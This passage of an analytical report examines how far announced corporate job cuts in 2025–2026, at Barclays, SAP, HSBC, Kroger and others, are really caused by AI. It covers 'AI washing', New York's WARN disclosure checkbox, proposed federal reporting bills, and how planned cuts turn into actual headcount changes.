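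Most of the AI tools Kroger described in September don't do the work of head-office staff. Some forecast demand or personalize discounts, others help customers plan meals, and the company is building AI agents to help store teams decide which tasks to do first. KSL's *Kroger plans to eliminate 3,000 corporate roles*, a reprint of a Reuters story, also mentions models that manage workflows, which could affect office jobs more directly.

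Foran said the savings would help Kroger lower its prices and invest in store employees. So Kroger, like Meta, is moving money away from office wages, but largely toward cheaper groceries. Reuters reports that Kroger had lowered a sales target and was trying to compete better with Walmart and Aldi. Kroger had already cut about 1,000 corporate roles in June 2025. A new chief executive facing that competition might have cut office jobs even without AI.

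British American Tobacco and Dow have the largest entries among manufacturers, unless HP is counted at the upper end of its range. Mawson describes the tobacco company's cuts and outsourcing as parts of a broader overhaul driven by AI. It is unclear what "automation" covers in Dow's 4,500 cuts. Chemical plants used automatic controls long before chatbots existed, and a list that includes both AI and automation doesn't distinguish jobs cut because of an AI agent in the finance department from jobs cut because of a new control system on a production line.

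The same problem arises with Procter & Gamble, the maker of Pampers and Tide. It plans to use automation to cut its product-supply staff by 20% to 30% by 2030, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of American job-cut data. These staff make goods and get them to stores, so robots in factories and warehouses could account for much of the reduction. CFi.CN also reports that the American insurer Allstate plans to cut staff as part of a project to become more efficient with AI, but gives no number.

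Neither plan would be easy to add to the Reuters total. Procter & Gamble's figure is a range of percentages for one part of its workforce, which can't be converted into a number of jobs without knowing how many people work there. For Allstate, there is nothing to add yet. Still, both plans fit a wider change in November, when most of the employers that blamed AI for cuts were outside the technology industry, according to CFi.CN's account of the Challenger report.

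### Barclays' 5,000 cuts, part by part

Barclays gave more detail than most companies. When it published its plan to cut 5,000 jobs with its results on October 22, it had already cut about 1,000 in the first half of 2026 and expected to cut the other 4,000 by the end of December, according to DIGIT's *Barclays to Cut 5,000 Jobs Amid AI Expansion* (2026). About a fifth of these "potential" cuts had therefore happened months before the headlines. Some of the other 4,000 may also have happened by then, because they include cuts in the third quarter, which had ended three weeks earlier.

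The bank's finance director, Anna Cross, then said that about 60% of the bank's actions related to support functions, "including fewer developers as AI makes our people more productive". News outlets disagree about what the 60% refers to. Chapman applies it to all the cuts, which would mean 3,000 jobs. Human Resources Director's *Barclays cuts 5,000 jobs as it leans on AI to lower costs* (2026) applies it only to the cuts in the second half of the year, which would mean 2,400. EconoTimes' *Barclays Expects Workforce Reduction of About 5,000 in Cost Drive* (2026) warns that it describes restructuring actions and isn't a stated share of the jobs. This reading is the most cautious and the closest to Cross's words, but it means the number of support jobs being cut is unknown.

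The first two rows of the table divide the 5,000 by date. The next two divide them by type of work, using both readings that give a number.

| Part | What Barclays disclosed | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2026 | Already cut | 1,000 |
| Second half of 2026 | Expected by the end of December | 4,000 |
| Support functions, including developers | About 60% of actions | 2,400–3,000 |
| Other work | The remaining 40% | 1,600–2,000 |
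| Call centers | 10% fewer calls in a year | No figure |
| Branches | About 10% fewer staff per branch in a year | No figure |

Call centers and branches presumably make up much of the other work, but Barclays did not say how many jobs each would lose. Those numbers can't be calculated from the two 10% figures without knowing how many people work in each place. The figures also describe the past year, so they may partly reflect jobs lost before 2026.

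At Barclays, call centers come closest to having software take over a task. Cross said that better technology for customers had reduced the number of calls, and Mawson added that technology had also made call center staff more productive. If, for example, calls fell by 10% and each employee handled 5% more, the bank would need about 14% fewer people to answer the phone. But a better banking app can reduce calls without any AI, and the number of staff per branch can likewise fall because customers visit less often.

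The developers are an example of higher productivity, and the only group whose cuts Cross tied directly to AI in that statement. They make up an unknown share of the 2,400 to 3,000 jobs in support functions. Chief executive C.S. Venkatakrishnan called AI "the icing on the cake, not the cake" and, according to the BBC, said that not all of the cuts were due to AI. He attributed the cuts to years of investment in technology, according to *Barclays to axe 5,000 jobs in 2026 after banking on AI savings* (Norman, 2026). The trade union Unite accused Barclays of "using AI as an excuse".

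Some of the cuts also free up money for other spending, as at Meta. Barclays expects more than £1.1 billion in gross efficiency savings in 2027 but forecasts that its total costs will fall by only about £100 million, to £18.4 billion. Increases in other costs would offset the remaining £1 billion or so. These could include pay rises and inflation as well as new technology, though a slide in the bank's presentation described the aim as creating "capacity for investment".

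Barclays has also not published a regional breakdown of the 5,000 job cuts, so employees at its large Glasgow campus, for example, can't tell from the announcement how many of those jobs are there. *Human Resources Director*, citing the BBC, reports that the cuts focus on the British retail bank but that a significant share will probably fall in India, where Barclays does some back-office work for its British operations.

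## How far AI is the real cause

Barclays says AI lets it manage with fewer developers, and the union Unite says the bank is using AI as an excuse. Who is right depends on whether Barclays would have cut the same jobs at the same time without AI, which nobody can observe directly. The same test applies to attribution in general, the judgement that AI and not something else caused a given cut.

AI caused a job loss if the job would have survived without it. If the job would have gone a year or two later anyway, AI only brought the loss forward. If it would have gone on the same day, AI made no difference, whatever reason the company gave. One announcement can include all three kinds of loss. If a company cuts 1,000 jobs and would have cut 700 without AI, AI caused 300 of the losses, but a tally of AI-linked cuts will normally include all 1,000.

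Whether AI caused Meta's layoffs also depends on what "without AI" means. If there had been no AI boom, Meta would not have needed to save money for data centers, so in that sense AI probably caused many of the layoffs. This is the right comparison for judging how AI affects employment. For judging whether AI can do people's jobs, the right comparison is a Meta whose own staff had no AI tools, and in that case most of the layoffs would probably have happened anyway.

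Even an honest company statement can't settle this, because executives don't know what they would have decided without AI. Companies also have incentives both to over-report and to under-report AI-driven layoffs, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI Layoff Announcements Are a Poor Proxy for AI’s Impact on Jobs* (2026). In Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Challenger and the labor data firm Lightcast suggest a sensible minimum standard: the plan must name the work that AI changes. Barclays' remark about developers roughly meets that standard, but Coinbase's aim of becoming "lean, fast, and AI-native" falls short because it doesn't name that work.

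### Other reasons to cut jobs in 2025 and 2026

Companies had many other reasons to cut jobs. Many had hired heavily during the pandemic and later had more staff than they needed. Deloitte's *Is AI driving unemployment?* attributes much of the job market's weakness to ordinary cost control after the inflation of 2021–22 and the interest rate rises that followed. According to an economist at the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, some companies blame AI to avoid telling investors they have had trouble with tariffs and falling immigration (Fortune, 2026). New chief executives often restructure, as at Kroger and Nestlé. Some employers move work to cheaper countries.

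In 2025, employers cited these older reasons more often than AI. In the first 11 months, they attributed 55,000 American job cuts to AI and 245,000 to market and economic conditions, according to the Challenger figures in the same Fortune article.

Each rival cause should leave traces that a researcher can look for.

| Rival cause | What to expect if it explains the cuts |
|---|---|
| Pandemic overhiring | Deepest cuts at companies that grew fastest in 2020–2022, including in jobs that AI can't do |
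| Tariffs | Cuts mostly at importers and exporters, soon after tariffs change |
| Weak demand | Falling sales, and cuts in most kinds of work |
| Interest rates | Heavier cuts at companies with a lot of debt |
| Offshoring | New openings for the same work in another country |
| New chief executive | Cuts soon after the appointment, in companies with and without AI |

Timing alone does little to show whether AI caused the job cuts. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, just as the pandemic hiring binge ended, so either could explain a decline in technology jobs that began then.

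Comparing groups of jobs works better. If AI is the cause, jobs made up of tasks that AI can do (exposed jobs) should shrink more than other jobs over the same period, while interest rates should affect both. The estimated effect of AI is the difference between the two changes. If exposed jobs fall by 12% and the rest by 8%, the estimate is 4 percentage points. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have changed at the same rate without AI. That is doubtful here, because software companies did a lot of the overhiring and software jobs are among the most exposed to AI.

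In July 2025, Brendon Bernard, an economist at the job site Indeed, compared technology job postings with those in the rest of the economy (Fortune, 2025). Technology postings were 36% below their early 2020 level, but they had moved much like other postings, including those for work with little exposure to AI. A general slump in hiring therefore seemed to explain most of the fall. However, postings measure hiring, not layoffs, and AI tools have improved a great deal since then.

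### AI washing

AI washing means blaming AI for job cuts made for other reasons. Quartz explains that the term comes from "greenwashing" and covers cuts caused by overhiring, thin margins or slow demand. Oxford Economics' *Evidence of an AI-driven shakeup of job markets is patchy* (2026) found no sign that companies were replacing workers with AI on a significant scale. Ben May, the firm's director of global macro research, said in the report that some companies were probably trying to "dress up layoffs as a good news story", according to CBS News. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has also warned of AI washing, although he sells AI and so has an interest in playing down the job losses it causes.

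The lack of numbers strengthens the suspicion that AI is an excuse. Axios' *AI becomes the easy alibi for waves of layoffs* (2026) looked at Coinbase, Block, Pinterest and Shopify, which had all tied cuts or restructurings to AI. None appeared to have given concrete figures for AI productivity on earnings calls beforehand, though a company that had measured a large gain would presumably have wanted investors to know.

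The most quoted evidence of AI washing is a survey of 1,000 American hiring managers by the careers website Resume.org. NJBIA's *Survey Finds 6 in 10 Companies Make AI the Scapegoat for Layoffs* reports that 59% said they emphasize AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders" than citing financial constraints. Built In's *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it ‘AI Washing’?* reports that only 9% in the same survey said AI had fully replaced certain roles, and 45% said it had partly reduced the need for new hires.

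The 59% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because managers can emphasize a reason without having invented it. A manager whose team really did need fewer people because of AI could still agree with the statement. The statement also combines a practice with a motive, and hiring managers rarely write the announcements that Reuters collects. Founder Reports' *AI Layoffs by Company* (2026) says that nearly six in ten companies admit they call cuts AI-driven "when the real reason is financial", which goes well beyond what the managers agreed to. The survey does support the claim that managers find AI the more presentable explanation.

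In February 2026, Resume.org asked nearly 1,000 American business leaders how far AI was the reason for eliminating roles. According to Founder Reports, 21% said it was the only reason, 19% said it was the main one, and 26% said it was one of several. About two thirds therefore said AI played a part, but fewer than a third of those said it was the only reason.

Employers made many of the cuts because of what they expect AI to do later. Harvard Business Review surveyed more than 1,000 executives around the world in December 2025, and over 600 said they had made layoffs in anticipation of AI's future abilities, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claimed 1,100 percent increase in AI-driven layoffs in 2025 might be misleading*. Only 2% said they had made large layoffs because of what AI was actually doing. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the first covers layoffs of any size and the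 second only large ones, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it.

Job cuts made in anticipation of AI are attributable to it if executives would have kept those jobs without AI, even though no software does the work yet. Such cuts are not AI washing, but they are poor evidence of what AI can do. Expected cuts have also exceeded actual ones. Mawson cites a McKinsey survey in which 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce headcount over the following year, and a year later 14% reported reductions.

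*A CCO's Guide to Layoff Messaging in the Age of AI* (2026), by the research firm Gartner, attributes under 1% of 2025 layoffs directly to AI productivity gains. Employers blamed AI for about 4.5% of the American cuts they announced in the first 11 months of that year. If the two percentages describe roughly the same layoffs, productivity gains explain at most about a fifth of the cuts that employers blamed on AI. The rest would include cuts made to pay for AI spending, cuts made in anticipation of AI, and cuts made for other reasons but blamed on AI (AI washing). The figures do not cover 2026, when AI tools became much more capable.

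### Whether investors reward the story

AI washing makes the most sense if shares rise when a company blames AI for layoffs, and on average they don't seem to. Mark Ma, who researches how technology changes business, examined hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by American public companies over five years. He writes in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) that the average return after the layoff announcements was close to zero, and that the reaction was negative or near zero in more than half of cases.

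In CNBC's tally of 23 S&P 500 companies that tied layoffs to AI, 13 were trading below their announcement-day price on May 15, 2026, by about 25% on average, according to Briefs' *Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI* (2026). But if each share had been equally likely to rise or fall, 13 or more of the 23 would have fallen about a third of the time. The 25% average also excludes the companies whose shares rose. The tally covers periods of different lengths, during which share prices can move for many reasons, and it doesn't adjust for the overall market's movement.

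Goldman Sachs compared the explanations companies gave for layoffs, which is closer to the choice an executive faces. According to Particle News' *Goldman Sachs Finds AI Layoff Announcements Now Drive Stock Declines*, shares fell about 2% on average after companies described layoffs as automation or restructuring, and fell further when they used the word "restructuring". An executive who has to announce cuts may therefore still do best to talk about automation, even though the shares will probably drop.

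Goldman also found that companies announcing cuts had weaker profit growth than others in their industries, and faster growth in capital spending, debt and interest costs. Ordinary cost pressure could explain this pattern, but so could AI spending. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's capital spending rose from $53 billion in 2023 to $133 billion in 2025. At the biggest AI spenders, debt and interest costs are therefore a poor way to tell whether cuts stem from AI spending or ordinary cost pressure.

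Other chief executives will remember that Block's shares jumped when it announced its cuts. In early May it was the only one of Axios' four companies whose shares were beating the S&P 500 for the year. A critic quoted in the same Fortune article on AI spending called Block "an incredibly inefficient business" and said AI was an excuse for cuts it would have had to make anyway. Investors could have welcomed the cuts because they thought Block was inefficient, even if they didn't believe AI was the reason for them.

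### Reasons to leave AI out

Executives who worry about public reaction have the opposite motive, because it is safer to attribute layoffs to efficiency than to AI. Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025) quotes a Bloomberg article on the "real reputational risk" of explicitly attributing a layoff to AI or automation. Staff who keep their jobs may wonder whether they are next, and a union may demand a say in which tools the company uses.

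Official documents can be vaguer about the reasons for job cuts than chief executives are. GitLab's regulatory filing described its cuts as a realignment of the company's operating structure, and only its chief executive's public comments linked them to AI, according to Founder Reports. Dell shrank from 108,000 employees to 97,000 while it shifted investment toward AI, but it attributed the reduction to "ongoing business modernization initiatives", which leaves AI's role unclear.

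The larger omission is probably reduced hiring. If a company with 1,000 employees loses 10% of its staff each year and replaces nobody, it will have 810 after two years, with no layoffs to announce. *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (2026) describes hiring freezes of this kind as the main way AI is affecting the workforce. *Is AI Coming For Your Team Next?*, by the research firm Forrester, cites a 2025 survey in which 58% of business leaders had slowed hiring until they knew more about AI's effect on their operations, even though 75% agreed that AI doesn't replace employees. In the February 2026 Resume.org survey, 21% of companies had already frozen entry-level hiring because of AI.

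AI can also cost jobs at companies that don't use it. The Foundation for American Innovation gives the example of an early adopter that outcompetes a rival and forces it to downsize. The rival will probably blame weak sales, which is correct as far as it knows. Chegg, which sells homework help, is a rare case of a company that blamed AI for shrinking its business.

A skeptic can reply that hiring freezes, like layoffs, need evidence that AI caused them. High interest rates and tariffs also make employers cautious about hiring, and saying they are waiting to see what AI does sounds better than saying they are waiting for customers. People who think companies hide AI's role can point out that the 59% in the Resume.org survey concerns explanations that please stakeholders, and the same managers may well tell their staff something else.

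Both sides can be right, because companies may exaggerate AI's part in the cuts they announce and also say nothing about the people they never hired. Exaggeration is the more serious problem for the Reuters count, because Reuters lists announced and reported cuts and almost no hiring freezes.

### New York's question about automation

In March 2025, New York became the first American state to ask employers about technology when they give notice of large layoffs. The state's Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires this notice from businesses with at least 50 employees. *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025) explains that the main triggers include a layoff of 250 or more full-time workers within 30 days, and a layoff of 25 or more if they make up at least a third of the site's workforce. Employers usually have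 to file 90 days ahead.

New York's layoff notice form now has a mandatory checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. An employer that ticks it must name the technology, according to the National Law Review. *New York Requires Companies to Disclose AI Role in Mass Layoffs* reports that more than 160 companies filed notices covering nearly 28,300 workers in roughly the first year, and none of them ticked the box.

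Taken at face value, this is strong evidence that few companies should have ticked the box. If a fraction *p* of companies should have ticked it and all of them answered truthfully, the chance of getting no ticks from 160 companies would be (1 − *p*)^160. That chance falls below 5% once *p* is more than about 1.9%, so the true share would very likely be under 2%. If the true share were 5%, the chance would be less than one in 3,000.

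It is hard to take at face value, though. The wording covers any automation that contributed to the layoffs, even if it wasn't AI or the main cause. Of 160 companies making large layoffs, a few probably installed software that contributed. Companies also have a reason to leave the box empty, since ticking it brings a second question and possibly a newspaper story. Briefly's *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York*, a repost of a WIRED story, adds that companies can take decades to reorganize fully around a new technology, so an employer may honestly not know whether automation contributed.

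Some employers will also be right to leave the box empty even where AI was the cause, because a company that cuts jobs to pay for chips hasn't automated anything. The safest conclusion is that employers describe job cuts differently on a government form than they do to shareholders, which casts some doubt on both accounts. That difference doesn't provide a usable estimate of how many New Yorkers lost their jobs to AI.

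### Comparing jobs with measured AI use

Comparing employers' job numbers with how much AI they use is a better test than relying on what they say. Hale (2026), in *New report claims companies which embrace AI also add more workers (eventually)*, describes a study in which employment at the heaviest adopters rose by around 10% during their first two years with AI. The data covered 22,000 companies, according to the Israeli news story *מסך עשן* ("Smoke screen"; Walla, 2026).

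The result does not prove "exactly the opposite" of what chief executives say, as The Jerusalem Post's *The dirty trick behind the massive tech layoffs* claims. Growing companies have more money and more reason to buy new tools, so growth may have led to AI use as well as AI use to growth. A company that grew by 10% might have grown by 15% without AI, and would then have lost jobs by the test used here. An average over 22,000 companies can also hide cuts at a few dozen very large ones, which are the companies on Reuters' list. Still, the study makes it hard to argue that heavy use of AI normally shrinks a company within two years.

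*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) tracks headcount at large American companies from 2016 to 2025, grouped by how far they have adopted AI. Among technology companies, the deeper adopters tend to be larger, so adopters and non-adopters probably differed before AI arrived. According to the paper, heavy adoption might not show up as mass layoffs because companies may cut roles exposed to AI while hiring for new ones related to it, or because the layoffs may come later. The data end in 2025, so they can't rule out later layoffs, and nearly all the cuts in the Reuters count date from 2026.

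Ma's research links AI to layoffs through spending. As announcements of AI investment became more frequent, so did announcements of job cuts attributed to AI, and Ma thinks this is unlikely to be a coincidence. Some companies began laying people off to free up capital before they invested in AI, so software from that investment can't have taken over the work. But if the sample relies on what companies said about their layoffs, AI washing could produce much of the same pattern, since a company that has just announced a big AI investment can easily cite AI as the reason for its next cuts.

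A convincing study of the Reuters count would need to follow individual jobs. It would record which tasks each job involved, when the employer brought in a tool that could do them, and what happened to the same job at similar companies without the tool. Employers hold most of that information, and nobody can currently make them hand it over.

### Bills that would make employers report

The best-known American proposal is the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act*, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced on November 5, 2025. Under the bill, the Department of Labor would receive reports on layoffs linked to AI from large companies and from federal agencies. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Unveil Bill Requiring AI Layoff Reporting* adds that the reports would be quarterly and would also cover positions left unfilled because of AI, and any hiring and retraining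 that AI led to. The results would go into a public report, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025).

Such reports would fill two gaps in the Reuters count, which includes neither unfilled positions nor new jobs. But employers would still decide which cuts were due to AI, and New York's experience suggests that many would report none. It would help to require verifiable facts, such as the tool's name, the date it came into use and the tasks it took over. Even then, an employer could only estimate how many people it would have cut without the tool.

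The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. If the Warner–Hawley bill has not passed by the time the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it lapses and the senators will have to reintroduce it. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which the law firm last updated on August 3, lists only one AI bill as enacted, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* counts six bills on AI and work introduced in Congress in the year to March 15, 2026.

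New York's checkbox exists because Governor Kathy Hochul told the state's labor department to collect the information, but the legislature has not written it into the WARN Act. State senator Jeremy Cooney introduced a bill to do so on January 16, 2026, which would require employers to disclose AI or automation "as a factor in workforce reductions" (New York State Senate, 2026). Because the bill names AI, it would be harder for an employer to argue that a chatbot doesn't count as "technological innovation". A company that cuts staff to pay for AI could still argue that it had not used AI to reduce its workforce.

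## How a planned cut becomes a lost job, or does not

Reuters adds most cuts to its list when a company announces them, and a few earlier. At that point many of the jobs still exist. A plan can grow, shrink or turn into something other than job cuts before the last person leaves.

A large cut typically goes through six stages. Managers study where the company could save money and work out how many jobs to cut. Somebody may leak that number. The company then announces a plan, often with its financial results. Depending on the country, it gives legal notice or negotiates with workers' representatives. People leave over the following weeks or years. Finally, the company publishes its total staff in an annual report. By then it has also hired people, perhaps bought other businesses, and lost employees who resigned for their own reasons.

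### Studies and leaks

In late November 2026, SAP was between the first two stages. Dina reports that it had asked every department to find areas to cut, mainly in sales and in product and engineering. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that the company had not set a final number and that talks with labor representatives could change it. In *SAP Weighs at Least 10,000 Job Cuts in AI Restructuring*, Pritchard (2026) adds that the Financial Times also reported the plan and that SAP says it has made no decision.

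Numbers at this stage are often round, probably because they start as savings targets. Managers who want to save €1 billion a year on staff who cost €100,000 each will arrive at 10,000 jobs before anyone has chosen which ones to cut. Department heads then have good reason to argue for a smaller share of the cuts.

Leaked numbers are sometimes wrong. The one for Amazon was right, but Meta laid off about half as many people in April as the press had reported.

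SAP usually announces restructurings in late January, with its full-year results, so the 10,000 cuts may be confirmed, changed or dropped within weeks. Its accounts for the first half of 2026 show no sign of a program this large. SAP (2026) expected restructuring to cost at most €20 million for the whole year and had already recorded €19 million by the end of June. SAP says its 2024 program cost €3.1 billion. Managers may have drawn up the new plan after the summer, or may always have planned to record its cost in 2027.

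### HSBC's 20,000

HSBC has not settled its plan for 20,000 job cuts, but its workforce is already shrinking. It fell by 5,143 in the 18 months to the end of June 2026, including 2,559 in the last six, according to *滙控香港年半大減逾千人手 英國減幅更達10%* (2026) in the Hong Kong newspaper 星島頭條. That leaves 2,584 for all of 2025, so the pace roughly doubled in 2026. At the new pace, the bank would need almost four years to shed 20,000 jobs.

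The faster pace does not prove that HSBC has adopted the plan. Chief executive Georges Elhedery has been simplifying the bank's structure and cutting costs since taking over about two years ago, well before the 20,000 figure appeared in March. The staff figures are also net, so they combine layoffs with resignations, hiring and any sales of businesses. At most about 2,600 of the 20,000 jobs could have shown up in the net figure by June, and some of those losses came before March.

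HSBC is also hiring for AI work, but on a much smaller scale. A new center in Singapore will employ 100 AI specialists, according to Taipei Times' *HSBC announces plan to hire 100 AI specialists* (2026). In November Elhedery announced a similar institute in Hong Kong, and the bank plans AI training across its global workforce, according to The Straits Times' *HSBC to open Hong Kong AI Institute following Singapore launch* (2026). Training could reduce dismissals by preparing some employees for other jobs at the bank, but only if HSBC has those jobs to offer.

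### Notice in the United States, talks in Europe

In the United States, the federal WARN Act requires employers with at least 100 full-time workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff or plant closing. A mass layoff means 500 people at one site, or 50 if they make up at least a third of the staff there. The employer doesn't have to negotiate with workers unless a union contract requires it. Many companies send people home at once and keep paying them until the notice period ends.

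An American job-cut figure is therefore usually close to final when it becomes public. Federal notices are a poor way to check it, though, because the filing thresholds apply to each site separately. A company that dismisses 40 people at each of 25 offices can cut 1,000 jobs without filing a notice.

European Union law involves workers earlier, requiring an employer that is considering collective redundancies to consult their representatives while it can still change the plan. The talks must cover ways to avoid or reduce dismissals, as well as help such as retraining. The employer must also notify a public authority, and the dismissals normally can't take effect until 30 days later. In Germany, a works council elected by employees also negotiates severance terms. Management can reject the representatives' proposals, but it must treat its planned number of cuts as a proposal until the talks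 end. Britain kept similar rules after leaving the EU, and these cover the British jobs at HSBC, Standard Chartered and Barclays.

SAP's German employees also have a job guarantee through 2028, negotiated by their works council, according to Dina. heise online's *Like brushing your teeth* explains that under an earlier agreement, which ran until 2026, SAP would probably have to offer severance pay to cut German jobs. The German part of any new plan will therefore depend heavily on how many people accept an offer to leave.

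### SAP's 2024 program

In January 2024, SAP announced a restructuring that would affect about 8,000 positions. It expected voluntary leave and internal retraining to cover most of them, and said in the same announcement that it expected to end the year with about as many employees as it had then. A list of job cuts compiled that month would still have included all 8,000 positions.

| Date | What happened | Number |
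|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | SAP announces the program | About 8,000 positions |
| April 2024 | Details emerge from talks with employee representatives | 4,100 in Europe, of which 2,600 in Germany |
| By July 2024 | German employees apply to leave | 5,300 |
| July 2024 | SAP raises its estimate | 9,000–10,000 positions |
| December 2024 | Staff at the end of the year | 109,121, up 1,519 in a year |

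The regional split became public when an email from SAP's European works council leaked to the German newspaper Handelsblatt (Mitchell, *Staff Reps Slam SAP's Restructure*, 2024). The agreement in Germany offered voluntary leave to employees over 55, according to Eurofound's *SAP, Internal restructuring in World* (2024), an entry in the European Restructuring Monitor, an EU agency's database of large restructurings.

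heise online's *More people want to leave SAP than severance payments are planned* reports, citing Handelsblatt, that 5,300 people applied to leave SAP, more than a fifth of its German workforce. SAP had originally planned for 2,600 departures in Germany. It planned to approve 99% of the roughly 3,200 applicants who were old enough for early retirement, and around half of the other 2,100, who wanted severance pay to move to a different employer. At those rates, about 4,200 people would leave in Germany, 1,600 more than originally planned.

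That difference is large enough to explain most or all of the increase in July, when SAP raised its worldwide estimate by 1,000 to 2,000. Eurofound also attributes the increase to many employees being willing to accept redundancy. The estimate therefore grew because people liked the offer, not because AI had taken over more of their work. Some were also unhappy with pay rises below inflation and a new requirement to work in the office three days a week, which had little to do with AI.

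SAP described the 9,000 to 10,000 positions as "affected". Finance chief Dominik Asam told investors that the higher number did "not imply complete elimination of these roles" and that SAP was adjusting its mix of skills and locations, according to TechRadar's *Thousands more SAP jobs could be hit in company-wide restructuring*. The European works council considered "restructuring" a euphemism for cutting staff. Journalists have since described the same positions as cut or removed, and Jaiswal and More (2025) described them as "under review" in *German software maker SAP beats operating profit estimates for first quarter*, even though the program had ended by then.

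It is unclear how many people left. On an earnings call in April 2025, Asam said that SAP had "seen about 3,000 people leave" and had rehired some, according to SAP's transcript (2025). Asam didn't say over what period. If SAP approved about 4,200 departures in Germany alone, 3,000 can't be the total for the program, so it may refer to recent months or to a net figure.

The cost is better documented. €3.1 billion for 9,000 to 10,000 positions comes to between €310,000 and €350,000 each. Retraining someone presumably costs much less, so the average package for those who left was probably higher. Costs this high make waiting for people to resign an attractive alternative.

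### Why SAP's workforce still grew

SAP's filings confirm that its workforce was slightly larger after the program than before it. The table gives full-time equivalents, in which two half-time employees count as one. The figures come from two versions of SAP's *Social Performance* page, including its table for 2025, and from SAP's half-year report.

| Date | Staff | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
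| December 2022 | 106,312 | |
| December 2023 | 107,602 | +1,290 |
| December 2024 | 109,121 | +1,519 |
| June 2025 | 108,929 | −192 |
| December 2025 | 110,650 | +1,721 |
| June 2026 | 112,019 | +1,369 |

Acquisitions account for some of this growth, adding 912 people in 2024 and 375 in 2025. Without them, staff would still have grown by about 600 in the year when SAP carried out most of the program.

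SAP's mix of jobs changed more than its total headcount. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, the company lost about 900 positions in sales and marketing but gained 1,500 in research and development and another 1,500 in cloud and software. Staff numbers fell by about 750 in the Americas and rose by more than 2,100 in the Asia-Pacific region. They also rose by 1,600 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, although European employees were supposed to bear about half of the original cuts. General and administrative staff grew by 9%, even though SAP had justified the program partly by "AI-driven efficiencies".

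These are net changes, so they hide most of the departures and hires. An accountant in Germany who took early retirement and a developer in India who joined the same month cancel out in the total. The accountant's departure was still a job loss, at least for the local labor market, and German and Indian employment statistics would record the departure and the hire separately.

SAP resumed hiring soon after the program ended. In July 2025 Asam said the company would add "several thousands" of people before the end of the year (Mitchell, 2025, *SAP Plans to Hire "Several Thousand" Employees Before Year-End*). That month SAP also announced measures affecting another 1% to 2% of its staff, or up to 2,200 people. Eberhard Schick, the head of its works council, expected only voluntary departures but called replacing that share every year a change of culture (dpa-AFX, 2025, *'Kulturwandel'*). He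 wanted SAP to spend the severance money on training employees instead, particularly in AI.

Earlier restructurings at SAP followed much the same pattern. In 2015, when it had about 75,000 employees, it cut 2,250 posts and created a similar number in growing parts of the company, according to Fortune's *SAP to cut 2,250 jobs worldwide as it refocuses on Cloud* (2015). In 2019 it expected its workforce to grow from 96,500 to more than 100,000 during a restructuring, according to Eurofound. In 2023 it planned to cut about 3,000 roles while advertising over 1,000 vacancies, Fortune (2023) reports. SAP now employs 112,000 people, far more than its announced cuts since 2015 would suggest.

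On that record, the 10,000 cuts reported in November would again leave total staff roughly flat, but there are signs that SAP wants to shrink this time. It froze hiring in July 2026, and in November Asam told a conference that headcount had risen slightly over the year and that he "would be really surprised" if the trend did not reverse. In 2024, by contrast, the company promised from the start that headcount would stay stable.

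Attrition could account for much of the cut. SAP's employee turnover was 5.6% in June 2026, down from 8.2% a year earlier. If that is an annual rate, about 6,300 people leave each year. If SAP replaced none of them, it would have 10,000 fewer employees in a little over a year and a half, without paying severance. But SAP wouldn't choose who left, and a team that lost its only database specialist would need a new one, whatever the company's overall target.

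### Slow reductions at Mizuho and Standard Chartered

Mizuho has far more time than SAP, because its plan spreads up to 5,000 job cuts over ten years, or up to 500 a year on average. A workforce of 12,500 would shrink by 500 a year if 4% of employees retired or resigned annually and the bank hired no replacements. Mizuho might therefore carry out the whole plan without dismissing anyone. The people who lose out would then be those who might have joined the bank in the 2030s, who could not know they had been affected.

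Mizuho's ten-year plan also depends on what AI will do by 2036, and its managers can't know that in 2026. The bank may stop early because it needs people for other work, or it may cut many more than 5,000 jobs, which the phrase "up to" doesn't allow for.

Standard Chartered's chief executive, Bill Winters, said on November 3 that the bank had automated away about 25,000 roles in the 11 years since he joined and replaced them with others. He said it had about 100,000 employees, as it did when he arrived. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported his remarks in *渣打CEO回应AI失业潮* (2026).

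If Winters is right, the bank automated nearly 2,300 roles a year on average. Its current plan to cut more than 7,000 jobs by 2030 is slower, at about 1,750 a year, or 2,000 a year if 凤凰网's figure of 8,000 is used. The earlier losses drew little attention because the bank created as many jobs as it removed. It has not promised to do the same over the next four years. Winters's figures are round numbers from a conference panel, but they illustrate how large job losses can occur without reducing total employment.

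The new jobs did not necessarily go to the people whose old ones disappeared. Winters said the bank was happy to retrain staff and could attract new people if they left anyway. The current cuts will most affect the back offices in Chennai, Bangalore, Kuala Lumpur and Warsaw, and a clerk in Chennai may gain nothing from a new post for an AI engineer in Singapore.

### How often companies carry out their plans

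There is little systematic evidence on how announced cuts compare with completed ones. SAP is easier to check than most companies because it publishes staff numbers by region and function. Eurofound's entry on SAP has fields for planned job losses and the expected end date, but it doesn't give the number of people who left. The McKinsey survey that Mawson cites suggests that fewer cuts happen than companies expect, since far fewer respondents reported AI-related reductions than had expected them a year earlier. But the survey asked about expectations, and a company that has announced a specific number to its shareholders is under more pressure to deliver it.

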